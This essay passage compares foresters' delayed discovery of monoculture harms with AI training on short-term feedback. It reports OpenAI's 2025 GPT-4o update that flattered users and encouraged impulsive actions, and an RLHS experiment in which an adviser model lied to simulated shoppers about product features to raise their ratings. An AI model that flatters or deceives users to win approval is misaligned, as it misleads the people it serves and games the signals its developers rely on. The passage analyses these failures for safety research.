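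John Wentworth explains in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) why this matters for safety. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He thinks that if AI can be made safe this way, humanity probably survives, so researchers should concentrate on cases where this process fails. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds*, a later response, asks whether careful iteration could turn a fairly powerful AI that is roughly under control into one that fully accepts correction. The post still describes trying to build a superintelligence of that kind as reckless and likely to fail.

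But fast training corrects only the errors that affect the score. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests before release tracked flattery, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

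OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, saw by Sunday that the model was behaving badly, and began withdrawing it on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The case supports both sides, because OpenAI's measurements missed the fault, much as a yield table left out the root channels, but the company found it within days.

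A short delay before a bad result appears gives little protection if the release is even faster. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI completed the release in two days, before it knew about the fault. The foresters worked far more slowly but also finished before the bad result came in. If they converted a normal forest of 80 hectares to spruce at one hectare a year, they had converted all of it by the time they replanted the first hectare, so they could not yet have seen a poor second crop.

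Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much harm rating too early can cause. They trained language models to advise shoppers. The adviser could see the price and features of three products, but the shopper, played by another language model, could not. They scored the outcome separately from the shopper's rating. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying 1,000 euros when a suitable television cost 800 scored 0.8.

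When the shoppers rated the advice at the end of the conversation, their ratings rose steadily during training while the outcomes got worse, until the average outcome score was below zero. In one example, the adviser falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted. When the shoppers instead saw the simulated result of their purchase before rating the advice, ratings and outcomes improved together. The main experiments used small models and simulated shoppers, but a study with human participants also favoured ratings given after the result was shown.

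The delay in this experiment is tiny compared with a forest rotation, since a shopper would discover the missing feature when the television arrived. Early ratings still did damage because the training never used what happened afterwards, and an early result that nobody records has the same effect on the model as a late one.

Liang and colleagues dealt with the delay much as foresters do with a growth simulator, by having a program predict the outcome. This works well for a question such as whether a television has the right resolution. It is harder to predict effects nobody has thought to include, as the BALANCE runs without air chemistry suggest. For example, a company might let AI do the work of its junior staff and see good results at once, then find ten years later that it has no experienced senior staff. A simulation would predict this shortage only if someone had included the training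 of junior staff in it.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) makes a broader version of this argument. He expects machine learning to increase people's ability to "get what we can measure" and thinks this could lead to a slow catastrophe rather than a sudden one. Some effects on later AI systems, such as model collapse, could also be slow.

There are reasons to worry less about slow harm from AI. People learn good judgment on tasks with quick results and then apply it to slow ones, and AI systems might too. Developers can also study conversations months later and use what they find in the next model. The evidence for slow harm is so far much weaker than the evidence for faults that appear within days or weeks. But widely used chatbots are only a few years old, so nobody could have observed a harm that takes decades to appear.

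### Does the delay excuse the foresters?

The delay excuses some of the foresters' ignorance. Nobody in 1800 could have known about the root channels in wet clay, and their critics had no measurements either.

The delay does not excuse the foresters' confidence, because Cotta had warned them in 1816 that a practice could look good and later do harm, and in 1828 he defended mixed stands. A forester who took him seriously could have kept part of each district in mixed forest and compared it with the rest. A century's wait for results is all the more reason to start the comparison early and to avoid converting everything in the meantime.

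The research stations were slow to make that comparison. According to Pretzsch, their trials between 1870 and 1919 were mainly about thinning and spacing in pure stands. In Bavaria, trials of mixed stands became common only from the mid-1990s, more than a century after Gayer's book on mixed forests. Researchers measured some mixed plots before then, but if they had set up many more in 1872, foresters would have had results from a full rotation by the 1970s, before the state forest services began converting spruce stands. The slow growth of trees does not explain why foresters waited so long to plant the trials.

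South Australia's recovery is some evidence that shorter cycles help. A forester who was 25 when the state began replanting its pines could have seen his colleagues adopt the remedy when he was about 66. But losses as large as South Australia's are also easier to notice than a loss of 10 percent.

Short cycles can also make it harder to separate causes if people change too much each time, as Brazil's eucalyptus growers do when they replace their clones. OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. After withdrawing the update, it could give only an early assessment that each change may have contributed to the model's flattery.
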